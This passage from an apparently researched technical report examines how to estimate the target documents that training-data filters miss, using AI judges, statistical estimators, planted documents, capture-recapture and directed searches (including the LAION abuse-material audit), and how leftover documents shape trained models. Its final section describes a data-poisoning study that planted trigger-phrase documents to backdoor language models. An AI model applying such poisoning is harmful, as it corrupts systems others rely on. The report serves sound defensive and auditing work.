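| *FUSE* | Safety in chemistry and biology conversations | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| *NormasTCU* | Relevance | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.53 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Harm in counselling | not given | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| *TRUE* | Relevance and usefulness | not given | about 0.20 to 0.45 |

In *MHSafeEval*, the AI and the experts agreed on 78% to 87% of samples. Its kappa looks much weaker because one verdict was far more common than the other, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

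AI judges agreed most closely with people when the question was specific, as Li and colleagues also found. When Gemini 3.1 Pro directly rated how far someone could carry out an answer's instructions, its agreement with the experts was 0.55 (weighted kappa). Agreement rose to 0.76 when their system split the question into a checklist and looked up evidence for each item. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.82.

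A model judge can agree with human annotators as often as they agree with each other and still give the wrong total. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), two medically trained annotators gave the same rating for the accuracy of evidence in 60% of conversations. GPT-5-mini matched one of them in 65% and the other in 63%. Yet it classified 69% of conversations as strong overall, compared with 48% after the annotators resolved their disagreements.

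GPT-5-mini was too generous and o3 too strict, so an auditor can't assume that a judge errs in a particular direction. A judge's errors may also be concentrated in one type of verdict. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), human assessors agreed with 94% of a model's "relevant" verdicts but only 68% of its "not relevant" ones. This pattern is a problem for a filter audit, which relies mainly on negative verdicts.

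Several of these judges are small or old, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. Imperfect labels can also be good enough for comparisons. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites evidence that rankings of search systems change little when AI labels replace human ones, though it describes heavy reliance on AI labels as risky. Similarly, AI labels might be good enough to determine which of two filters misses more target content, but not to estimate how much either misses.

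### Combining many AI labels with a few expert ones

In two-phase sampling, a cheap judge labels a large random sample, and experts then label a random subsample of it. The auditor can use the subsample to estimate the judge's errors.

Prediction-powered inference is one way of making the correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for an average:

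estimated rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ f_i − (1 ÷ n) × Σ (f_j − y_j)

The label f is 1 if the judge labels a document as a target and 0 otherwise, and y is the expert's label. The first sum runs over N documents that only the judge has labelled, and the second over n documents that both have labelled. The estimate is the rate at which the judge labels documents as targets, minus its average overcount.

Suppose a judge marks 2% of 100,000 documents. Experts read another 2,000, of which the judge marks 40. They confirm 26 of the 40 and find four targets that the judge did not mark, making 30 in all. The judge therefore overcounts by 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%, and subtracting this from 2% gives an estimate of 1.5%. The 95% interval is about ±0.42 percentage points, compared with ±0.53 from the expert labels alone.

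The estimator is correct on average however bad the judge is. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that its interval reaches the stated coverage as both samples grow, and they also give versions that don't rely on large samples. For averages, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians have long used. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimator has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples.

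The guarantee requires a judge that is independent of the expert labels. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which the predictor was fitted on the same labels used for the correction. When a tenth of the data had labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 58% of the time. An auditor who repeatedly adjusts the judge's prompt to match the experts therefore needs new expert labels for the final estimate.

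A weak judge can also make the basic estimate less precise than one based on expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of expert labels that a judge saves is roughly the square of its correlation with the true labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, so by that rule it would save about 3% of the human labels.

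For a rare target, the squared correlation is close to the judge's recall multiplied by its precision. In the example above, the judge found 26 of 30 targets with 65% precision, so a well-chosen weight would save more than half the expert labels. If a target instead makes up one kept document in a million, a judge that finds 90% of targets but wrongly marks one harmless document in 1,000 has a precision of about 0.09% and would save less than 0.1% of the labels. Without a well-chosen weight, the variance would be about 1,000 times the variance from expert labels alone.

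The judge is more useful if experts read all the documents it marks. Suppose it labels a random 10 million documents from a kept pile of 1 billion and marks about 10,000, including nine of the ten real targets in the sample. Experts can read those 10,000 in about 330 hours, and from the nine targets they can conclude with 95% confidence that the filter missed at least 470 in the whole pile. Suppose they also read 5,000 documents that the judge passed and find no targets. By the rule of three, about 600,000 targets could still remain among the documents in the pile that the judge would pass. A cheap judge therefore makes it much easier to show that a filter misses targets than to show that it doesn't.

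### When the judge and the filter share blind spots

An AI judge may be worst at finding the most important misses. For example, Llama 3.3 70B supplied the terms for the biology blocklist. If it also judged the kept documents, it might overlook the kinds of document that those terms had failed to cover.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges make similar mistakes as one another. In *NormasTCU*, kappa between AI judges ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, well above their agreement with people. Some of those judges were the same model with a different prompt, which accounts for the highest values. In *FUSE*, which used a 100-point scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the harmfulness of answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judges. For other model families, the gap was 1.4 to 2.6 points. A judge's relationship to the text's author can evidently affect its scores, and its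 relationship to the filter might too.

Defenders of the method can reply that the random expert subsample corrects for blind spots the judge shares with the filter. The correction compares the judge's labels with experts' labels on ordinary kept documents, so it accounts for any blind spot, whatever the cause. Shared blind spots widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

That works well when targets are common. If one kept document in 100 is a target and the judge overlooks half of them, 10,000 expert labels will include about 50 that it overlooked. If only one in a million is a target and the judge still overlooks half, there is only a 0.5% chance that 10,000 labels will include one it overlooked. The estimator is still correct on average, but almost no individual audit would show that the judge overlooks targets.

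In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that the intervals contained the true rate less often than they should for a target much more common than that. Their data included 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, about one in 640. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, as did intervals from plain random sampling. Intervals from three methods that also used the model to help choose which transactions to label contained it only 63% to 82% of the time.

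The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of these confident errors produced estimates of the fraud rate and its uncertainty that were too low. The objection about blind spots therefore remains largely valid for rare targets, because ruling them out would require an expert subsample about as large as an audit without a judge.

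### Borderline documents

Labelers can disagree without anyone making a mistake, because some documents are ambiguous. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), experts rechecked the classification of some difficult laboratory tests. In six cases they immediately agreed with the label most of the AI models had given. In four others they found the AI label plausible but gave no definite label, explaining that some tests could fit more than one class or that the descriptions left out too much. When a document fits two classes, more careful reading won't settle its label, so the class definitions need to be more precise.

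Many such cases could arise with the biology filter's target. WMDP, the benchmark that defines the target, covers six topics, including dual-use virology and bioterrorism. One of its sample questions is about what attributes a bioterrorist agent needs to be effective. A history of biological warfare might answer that in a paragraph, and two experts could reasonably disagree about whether the whole book is a target.

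The same human ratings can give different totals, depending on how many raters must agree before an item counts. At least ten people had rated each of the news-site comments that Wei and colleagues used, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them said it was. By that standard, 5.9% were toxic. The researchers also tried cut-offs of 83% and 95%, and fewer comments counted as toxic.

Suppose experts read 10,000 documents from the biology filter's pile of 375 million, and find two clear targets and 20 borderline ones. A narrow definition that counts only the clear targets gives an estimate of 75,000 misses, and a broad one that also counts the borderline documents gives 825,000. The upper confidence bound for the narrow estimate is 236,000, so the choice of definition matters more here than sampling error. A broader definition will probably also lower recall, since a classifier is likely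 to miss more of the borderline documents than of the clear ones.

A developer that decides borderline cases after seeing them can therefore influence its own miss count. It would be better to fix the definition in advance, with worked examples, and have people outside the filtering team rule on disputed documents. The auditor can also record answers to several narrow questions about each document, as Li and colleagues did. Someone with a stricter or looser definition could then recount the misses without paying for new labels.

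## Can misses be estimated without random sampling?

An auditor who can't afford millions of expert labels can instead use known target documents, a second classifier, or a search of the kept documents for particular kinds of text. These methods take far fewer labels than random sampling, but each depends on an assumption that the auditor can't fully check.

### Planting known targets

Suppose an auditor adds 1,000 known target documents to the unfiltered corpus and the filter flags 950 of them, a recall of 95%. If the filter also flags 19,000 real targets, and it catches real targets at the same rate as the added ones, then the corpus held 20,000 real targets and the filter missed 1,000.

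Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many errors remain in a program. H. D. Mills suggested it in internal memoranda, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Someone adds known errors to the program, and a tester looks for bugs without knowing which ones were added. In one of the report's examples, a program has 80 real errors and 20 added ones. The tester finds 25 errors, including six of the added ones. Six is 30% of the added errors, so the other 19 should be about 30% of the real ones, which gives an estimate of 63 real errors. If five of the 25 had been added errors, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and if four had been, it would have been 105.

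A developer can reduce this kind of sampling error by planting more documents. If a filter catches 950 of 1,000 planted documents, its recall on documents of that kind is at least 93.7%, with 95% confidence. Planting 1,000 documents takes far less work than labeling the 3 million random documents needed to guarantee 95% recall in the worked example, but the result applies only to documents like the planted ones.

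Statistically, the plants are a curated test set, with the same weaknesses as the ones that published filtering projects have used. But if the auditor inserts them as raw web pages and PDFs, they also test the software that extracts text, identifies languages and removes duplicates, any of which could garble a document before the classifier scores it. The auditor must keep a list of the plants and remove them before training, or the audit will add target content to the training data.

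The usefulness of the result depends on where the planted examples come from. Andrews (2005) tested this on programs with known faults and found that faults added by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while program-generated faults were similar to real ones. In text filtering, the error probably tends to go the other way, since known targets are often easier to catch than the rest. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, advises against placing much confidence in estimates of remaining faults, but recommends an estimate with known weaknesses over a guess.

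Varied plants are more informative, especially if the auditor reports each type separately. In this invented example, experts have also estimated how many real targets of each type are in the flagged pile:

| Type of document | Plants | Plants caught | Real targets flagged | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 800 | 792 (99%) | 9,900 | 100 |
| Forum posts | 150 | 120 (80%) | 8,000 | 2,000 |
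| Korean laboratory manuals | 50 | 10 (20%) | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 922 (92%) | 18,100 | 2,900 |

The overall catch rate of 92% would give an estimate of about 1,500 misses. The separate rates give nearly twice as many, because papers make up most of the plants but only about half of the real targets. The figure for Korean manuals is very uncertain. With ten of 50 plants caught, recall on them could be from 10% to 34%, or between about 400 and 1,800 misses.

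If the filter had flagged none of the planted Korean manuals, it would probably have flagged no other Korean manuals either. The auditor would then know that the filter can't recognise them, but not whether the corpus contains ten or ten thousand.

### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them and puts them back, then makes a second catch and counts the tags. For a corpus, two classifiers take the place of the two catches.

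Suppose one detector finds 900 targets, another finds 600, and 540 documents are on both lists. The second detector found 60% of the first one's targets. If it is just as likely to find a target that the first one missed, its 600 finds are 60% of all the targets in the corpus. This reasoning gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

total targets = found by first × found by second ÷ found by both = 900 × 600 ÷ 540 = 1,000

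Together, the two detectors found 960 different targets, so about 40 remain unfound. If the first detector is the developer's filter, it missed about 100 targets, and the second detector found 60 of those.

Now suppose the corpus also contains 1,000 targets that neither detector can recognise. The true total is 2,000 and the filter's recall is 45% instead of 90%, but the auditor still sees counts of 900, 600 and 540 and can't tell from them that the other 1,000 exist.

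The estimate is also too low when some targets are harder than others for both detectors. For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 easy targets and 1,000 hard ones. The first detector finds 90% of the easy targets and the second finds 80%, while each finds 10% of the hard ones. Even if their mistakes are unrelated within each group, the detectors will find about 1,000 and 900 targets, with 730 in common. The estimate is then 1,233 targets, although the corpus contains 2,000. Most of the targets that both detectors find are easy, so the overlap overstates the share of all targets that each detector finds.

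The estimate of misses is therefore too low when detectors are positively correlated, and classifiers for the same content are likely to be, especially if they were trained on the same documents. The Air Force report also describes the opposite error. Two testers who use different techniques may find different bugs, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. A detector for English text and one for Korean text would have this problem.

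This method does not work with the two stages of the biology filter, because the second stage runs only on documents that the first has flagged. Every target the second stage found would also be on the first stage's list, so the formula would always give zero as the number of targets the first stage missed. Both detectors have to search the whole corpus. People also have to confirm the finds, because a false alarm raised by only one detector would otherwise be counted as a target that the other missed.

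### What Chao's estimator adds

With more than two detectors, an auditor can use the number of targets that only one of them found (f₁) and the number that exactly two found (f₂). Chao's estimator for the number that none of them found is

f₀ = f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

If many targets turn up once and few turn up twice, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all.

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many chances, each with a low probability. If each of N targets turns up λ times on average, the expected counts are f₀ = Ne^(−λ), f₁ = Nλe^(−λ) and f₂ = Nλ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2, so f₁² ÷ (2f₂) equals f₀ exactly. If λ varies between documents, the true f₀ is at least as large as the formula gives, apart from sampling error. Chao's estimator therefore doesn't require all targets to be equally easy to find, but it estimates only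 a lower limit on f₀.

In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues tested the estimator on collections of scientific abstracts. A reviewer read documents selected in turn by five search methods, four of them different kinds of machine-learning classifier and the fifth random selection. In one example, 120 of the 2,481 documents in a collection were relevant. After 500 review decisions, the methods had found 92 of these, 40 by only one method and 33 by exactly two. The formula gives 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 24 relevant documents not yet found, for an estimated total of 116. The 95% interval ran from 103 to 145.

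They then simulated 2,820 reviews of 94 collections, with a target of 95% recall. A cautious version of the rule stopped the review when the upper end of the interval implied that the reviewer had reached the target. A less cautious version used the estimate itself. The table compares them with two rules that use a different and more efficient search method:

| Stopping rule | Average share of documents read | Average recall | Reviews that reached 95% recall |
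|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, estimate | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| Chao, upper end of interval | 40% | 95.9% | 70% |
| 200 irrelevant documents in a row | 41% | 98.1% | 89% |
| Search, then random sampling until a statistical test passes | 82% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The cautious rule stopped too early in three reviews out of ten, even though average recall was 95.9%. A reliable 95% interval would have failed much less often. This may be partly because the software checked the rule after every ten decisions and stopped at the first favourable result, which may have come from an estimate that was temporarily too low. The much simpler rule of stopping after 200 irrelevant documents did better for about the same amount of reading, though its search method accounts for some of the difference. The most reliable rule used random sampling and required reviewers to read most of the collection.

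These results probably overstate how well the method would audit a training corpus. The largest collection had about 48,000 documents, and at least 0.2% of the documents in every collection were relevant. One of the five methods picked documents at random, so it could find ones that all four classifiers would have ranked last. In a corpus of a billion documents, random selection would almost never find a rare target, and targets the classifiers missed would add nothing to f₁ or f₂.

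The formula also works poorly when there are only a few detectors and each finds most of the targets, because the Poisson approximation assumes that each detector has a low probability of finding a given target. For the two detectors that found 900 and 600 targets, the formula would give 163 unfound targets and Lincoln-Petersen gives 40, so an auditor couldn't treat the formula's result as a lower limit.

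### Searching the kept documents

An auditor can also look for misses where they seem likely. A keyword search finds documents that contain chosen terms, and an exact-match index finds every copy of a known passage. An embedding search represents each document's meaning as a list of numbers and finds the documents closest to a known target. A hash list contains short digital fingerprints of known files, so software can check for matches without anyone opening the files.

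Every target confirmed in the kept data is one the filter missed, so the number of distinct confirmed targets is a lower bound on total misses. If 12 are confirmed, the filter missed at least 12, whatever the rest of the data contains.

The best-known example involves LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion links to web images with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, had tried to filter out illegal content. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that the filter had missed.

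Before the study came out, the chief ethics scientist of Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and "none has been found," according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). The first sample the Stanford team checked, which came from an outside tip, also produced no matches.

Thiel described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

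1. The team selected links to images that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known abuse material.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such images, checked the matches.
3. The team used embeddings to find the nearest neighbours of confirmed images and ran those through PhotoDNA too.
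4. For images without a match, a separate classifier looked for abuse material that might be new, and the team sent its highest-scoring results to the Canadian Centre.
5. The team compared fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

At PhotoDNA's default limit of five queries a second, checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to choose which ones to check. The nearest-neighbour step shows how well this can work. In one part of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 confirmed matches led to 2,773 candidates. Of the 1,954 candidates still online, PhotoDNA matched 88 (4.5%), representing 43 different images.

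The study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The confirmed cases amount to about one entry in 5.8 million, so a random sample of a million images would probably have contained none of them.

The study calls its count "inherently a significant undercount" for several reasons. Lists of known abuse images are incomplete. The team had no access to LAION's original copies and could check only images that were still online, and about 30% of the links it tried were dead. It also relied on LAION's classifier to decide where to start, so an image with a low score was less likely to be checked. Thiel told Hendrix that his gut feeling was that the true number might be two to five times what the team had found, an informed guess that the search can't confirm.

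LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) matched its stored fingerprints against 16.2 million from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and against a list from the Stanford team. Because LAION had computed its fingerprints in early 2023, it could also identify images that had since gone offline. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones.

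LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on links to potential abuse material known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead. That is a reasonable limit on how many matched links still work, but a model could have learned from an image before its link died. The search would also have missed altered copies of known images, because it used fingerprints that change completely when a file is altered. PhotoDNA's perceptual fingerprints can match an image even after someone has cropped or resized it, as the IWF's *Separating fact from fiction* explains, but neither kind can match abuse images that nobody had reported. The search therefore doesn't support LAION's broader claim to have refuted estimates of many thousands.

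The lists also allow a rough capture-recapture estimate. The Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, the Stanford list 1,714 and the British list 18. Together that is 2,861 matches, 625 more than the number of links removed, presumably because some entries matched more than one list. If nearly all of that overlap is between the two larger lists, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 1,129 × 1,714 ÷ 625, or about 3,100 entries. The true number could be higher or lower. The Stanford team relied on the Canadian Centre to confirm its finds, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, while unconfirmed entries on the Stanford list may raise it. The estimate would also leave out new material that neither organisation could recognise.

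A later search had the same limitation. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a check of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The check found nearly 680 images of known or suspected abuse and other harmful images of minors, but the Centre did not search for abuse material it didn't already know about.

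Text auditors can use similar methods, but a changed header or a typing error can easily stop a whole-document fingerprint from matching. Searching for distinctive sentences is less sensitive to such changes. If the auditor runs the same search on the unfiltered corpus, the known documents found there can also serve as test documents, like ones planted deliberately. If this search finds 60 known target documents and 12 of them remain in the kept pile, the filter's recall on those documents is 80%.

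### What each method yields

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted targets | Conditional estimate of recall, and a diagnosis of which types the filter misses | Real targets may not resemble the plants |
| Two detectors | Conditional estimate of all targets | Both may miss the same documents |
| Chao's estimator | Estimated lower limit, if its assumptions hold | Targets invisible to every detector leave no trace |
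| Directed search | Lower limit on leakage, and examples of misses | Finds only what the auditor thinks to look for |

None of these methods can put an upper limit on leakage without an assumption about the undiscovered documents. They are most useful for deciding what to fix and where to sample. If a keyword search turns up three laboratory manuals in Korean, the auditor can plant other Korean manuals to see how often the filter misses them, then randomly sample the corpus's Korean text to estimate how many it contains.

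## How many missed documents does it take to change the trained model?

A developer who knows roughly how many target documents a filter missed still has to decide whether that is too many. Several research teams have studied this by training models on data with different amounts of target content left in and comparing what the models learned. They mostly used small models and harmless stand-ins such as Spanish, medicine and chess. The results are therefore better evidence of how the effect grows with the number of missed documents than of how many missed documents about weapons would be safe.

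### From miss rate to residual share

The amount of target content a model trains on depends on the filter's recall and on what replaces the removed documents. The residual share captures both. It is the prevalence of target content in the final training data divided by its prevalence before filtering.

If the developer replaces the removed documents with new ones from the same source and filters those too, the prevalence in the final data equals the elusion rate, which is the original prevalence times the false-negative rate, divided by the share of documents kept. A filter with recall r and no false alarms keeps a share 1 − πr of the documents, where π is the original prevalence. Dividing the elusion rate by π therefore gives

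residual share = (1 − r) ÷ (1 − πr)

If the filter also raises false alarms, the denominator becomes the share of documents it keeps.

| Prevalence of the target | Residual share at 97% recall |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 4.9% |
| 94.2% | 34.8% |

For rare targets, the residual share is almost equal to the false-negative rate. The last row is based on *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026), which filtered out chess games in which a player is ever in check. That happens in 94.2% of games, so most of the replacement games also contain a check, and the filter can miss those too. To reduce such games to 3% of their original share, the filter would need a recall of 99.8%.

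### The first misses have the largest effect

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, and tried to stop it from learning Spanish. They produced the Spanish stories by machine translation, so they knew the language of every story and could choose exactly how many Spanish ones the filter would miss. With ordinary filtering, the model's predictions of Spanish text improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories remained.

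The same miss rate can expose a model to very different amounts of target text. Missing 20% of the Spanish meant training on 144 million tokens of it, so a 1% miss rate would still let through about 7 million. In the worked example of 20,000 targets in a billion documents, a 1% miss rate would leave 200 documents, or about 200,000 tokens if each document had 1,000.

Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern with medical text. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They raised this error rate by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. Flipping 5% of them, for instance, raises it to about 15%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Even a small increase from a low error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the rate was high.

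Those flips created false alarms as well as misses, and they scattered the misses evenly over the medical text. Real misses tend to be concentrated in certain kinds of document, such as foreign-language manuals. A model trained on concentrated misses may learn one part of the subject thoroughly instead of getting fragments of the whole, and the experiment doesn't show which is worse.

Marosi and Antal offer a formula that helps to explain why the first misses matter so much. They removed the training signal for a chosen share of the examples of one skill. The text stayed in place, but the model got no training on predicting the tokens that showed the skill. They then compared models that had made equal progress on everything else. The formula uses odds, meaning the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. If f is the share of examples that remain, then

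odds with share f = f × odds when fully trained + (1 − f) × odds when never trained

Suppose a fully trained model is right 80% of the time (odds of 4) and a model with no examples is right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). With 3% of the examples, the odds are 0.03 × 4 + 0.97 × 0.25 = 0.3625. With 30%, they are 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 1.375.

| Share of examples left | Odds | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
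| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 3% | 0.36 | 27% |
| 30% | 1.38 | 58% |
| 100% | 4 | 80% |

In this example, 3% of the data provides 11% of the possible improvement, and 30% provides 63%. Missed documents have some effect however few there are.

The formula also implies that misses matter more when the fully trained model is very good. If its odds were 99 instead of 4, meaning it was right 99% of the time, a model with 3% of the examples would be right 76% of the time. That model's odds would be 31 times lower than the fully trained model's, compared with 11 times lower in the first example. The filter would therefore look more effective relative to an unfiltered model, even though the filtered model would be much more capable than in the first example.

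Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. At their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the filtered one on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation when they removed individual tokens, and about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Marosi and Antal found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as training progressed. Both results measure filtered models relative to unfiltered ones, but a developer worried about weapons also needs to know what the filtered model can do in absolute terms.

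The formula worked without adjustment for two skills. One was getting a king out of check, where its predictions of the odds were typically off by about 4% for the smallest chess models and 9% for larger ones. The other was naming the capitals of countries, in 7-billion-parameter models trained with 30% of the examples kept, where the typical error was about 15%, less than the difference between two training runs of the same design.

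The formula did much worse on six other skills, drawn from the board game Othello, a text notation for molecules, nested brackets and English grammar. Its predicted odds were typically off by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 for five of them, and by a factor of more than five for the sixth, a bracket skill. Marosi and Antal could describe these skills only by fitting extra parameters to the results. So the formula is a useful guide to the general shape of the relationship, but a developer can't use it to calculate how much weapons knowledge a given miss rate will produce.

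Removing whole documents was also slightly less effective than removing the training signal. When Marosi and Antal filtered out entire chess games until the same share of examples remained, this delayed learning the skill by 78% to 87% as much as removing the training signal did.

### What models learn without any target documents

The formula includes the odds of a model that has never trained on the target because such a model can still learn part of the skill from other text. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games in which no player was ever in check, then tested them on positions with a check. In 65% to 68% of games, the legal reply that these models rated most probable was the one the human player had chosen. For fully trained models, the figure was 68% to 71%.

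The models had learned a lot from ordinary play about how to reply well to check. In a related test, a model with no training signal on replies to check could distinguish good replies from bad ones, but it still put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

Other skills depend almost entirely on direct examples. In the molecular notation, a digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. A model with no training on these digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. The probability rose to 0.36 two training steps after the researchers restored the examples.

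Their most practical test used the programming language Rust, which made up about 0.22% of the web text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data with Rust documents cut to 3% of their usual share. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same level of general progress. On 212 programming tasks, 18% of its attempts compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. The filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's performance on the first measure but only 40% on the second, so the apparent effect of a filter depends a lot on the test.

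The experiment included no model of that size trained on data without any Rust, so it can't show how much of the 52% came from the remaining documents and how much from other programming languages. As with gpt-oss, the model may have learned from missed documents or from harmless text.

### Unsafe images from a filtered training set

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate those two explanations in *No Safe Dose*, a study of image generators. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on image collections that differed in their share of unsafe images, as judged by a classifier called LlavaGuard. They then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit violence, nudity or other unsafe content.

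| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe images in output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Here too, the first unsafe images had the largest effect. Raising their share of the training set from zero to 1.2% added about four percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. On harmless prompts, the amount of unsafe training data made no detectable difference.

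The 16.6% in the first row could have come from unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed, so Friedrich and colleagues checked the supposedly clean collection with three other classifiers. At least two of the three classified 1.0% of its images as unsafe, which the team considers far too little to explain the unsafe output. This argument is weak on its own, because in the same experiment a share of just 1.2% unsafe images raised the unsafe output by four percentage points.

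Their second test is more convincing. They kept only the images that all four classifiers judged safe, discarding another 14.7% of the collection, and trained a new model. Its unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. When they compared two collections of about 769,000 images each, the stricter filter lowered the rate from 15.3% to 13.8%. Missed images may therefore account for two or three points of the original 16.6%, but most of it probably has another cause, unless all four classifiers missed the same images, which the test can't rule out.

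Most image generators train on photographs and artwork from the web, but this collection consisted of AI-generated images. The team therefore repeated the experiment with 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had passed, and unsafe output rose to 23.1%. The result shows that the problem isn't limited to synthetic images, but it is weaker evidence about misses because LlavaGuard may miss more unsafe content in real images.

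Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can probably assemble unsafe pictures from elements that are safe on their own. They also replaced the part of the system that interprets the prompt with a version trained to suppress unsafe concepts. Unsafe output from the model trained on filtered data then fell to 9.6%, a larger reduction than stricter filtering had achieved.

### What the biology filter's misses did

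O'Brien and colleagues trained models that provide a test closer to the real concern. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Some used data filtered by the blocklist alone (one-stage), and others used data filtered by the blocklist and then the classifier (two-stage). The classifier adds misses, so comparing the models should show whether the extra misses matter.

The team used two tests of the biology they wanted to keep out. The first was a multiple-choice test that excluded questions other models could answer from the options alone. The second did not show the model the options together, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

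| Main training data | Final-stage data | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| One-stage | One-stage | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| One-stage | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | One-stage | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters lowered both biology scores substantially, with only small differences between filters. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that using two stages for the main training data keeps out slightly less biology. This is uncertain because the tests had 868 and 1,076 questions, which gives standard errors of about 1.6 and 1.3 percentage points respectively, and because each row comes from a single training run.

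The extra misses may have had little effect because there were few of them. The second stage let back in only documents that it scored as having about a 1% chance or less of being a target. The version with a 50% threshold let more documents back in, so it would have been a better test. The team released a model trained on that version but left it out of this comparison. Running the same two tests on it would take little work and would show more about the effect of misses.

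The results suggest that a model can train on many missed documents without learning enough to pass a test. If the filter's recall on the web was as high as on its test set, about 72,000 target documents remained in the main training data. The model trained with one-stage filtering throughout did no better than guessing when the researchers scored answers separately. A larger model might have learned more from the same documents. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36% on this test, which left little room to detect partial knowledge.

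Test scores also don't show how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did. They could still answer questions when given a passage containing the answer, so even a filter with perfect recall doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous text that someone gives it.

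Missed documents may weaken a model's resistance to retraining even when they barely affect its test score. Marosi and Antal restored the missing training signal to small chess models that had made equal general progress. Models that had kept 3% of the examples learned the skill with a quarter as much training as models that had kept none. Nobody knows whether the same ratio holds for biology in large models, but the result is a reason to care about misses that don't show up on a test if anyone can download and retrain the model.

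### Why 250 planted documents are a poor guide

One widely cited result seems to suggest that a few hundred missed documents would be dangerous in any corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted malicious documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the trained model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

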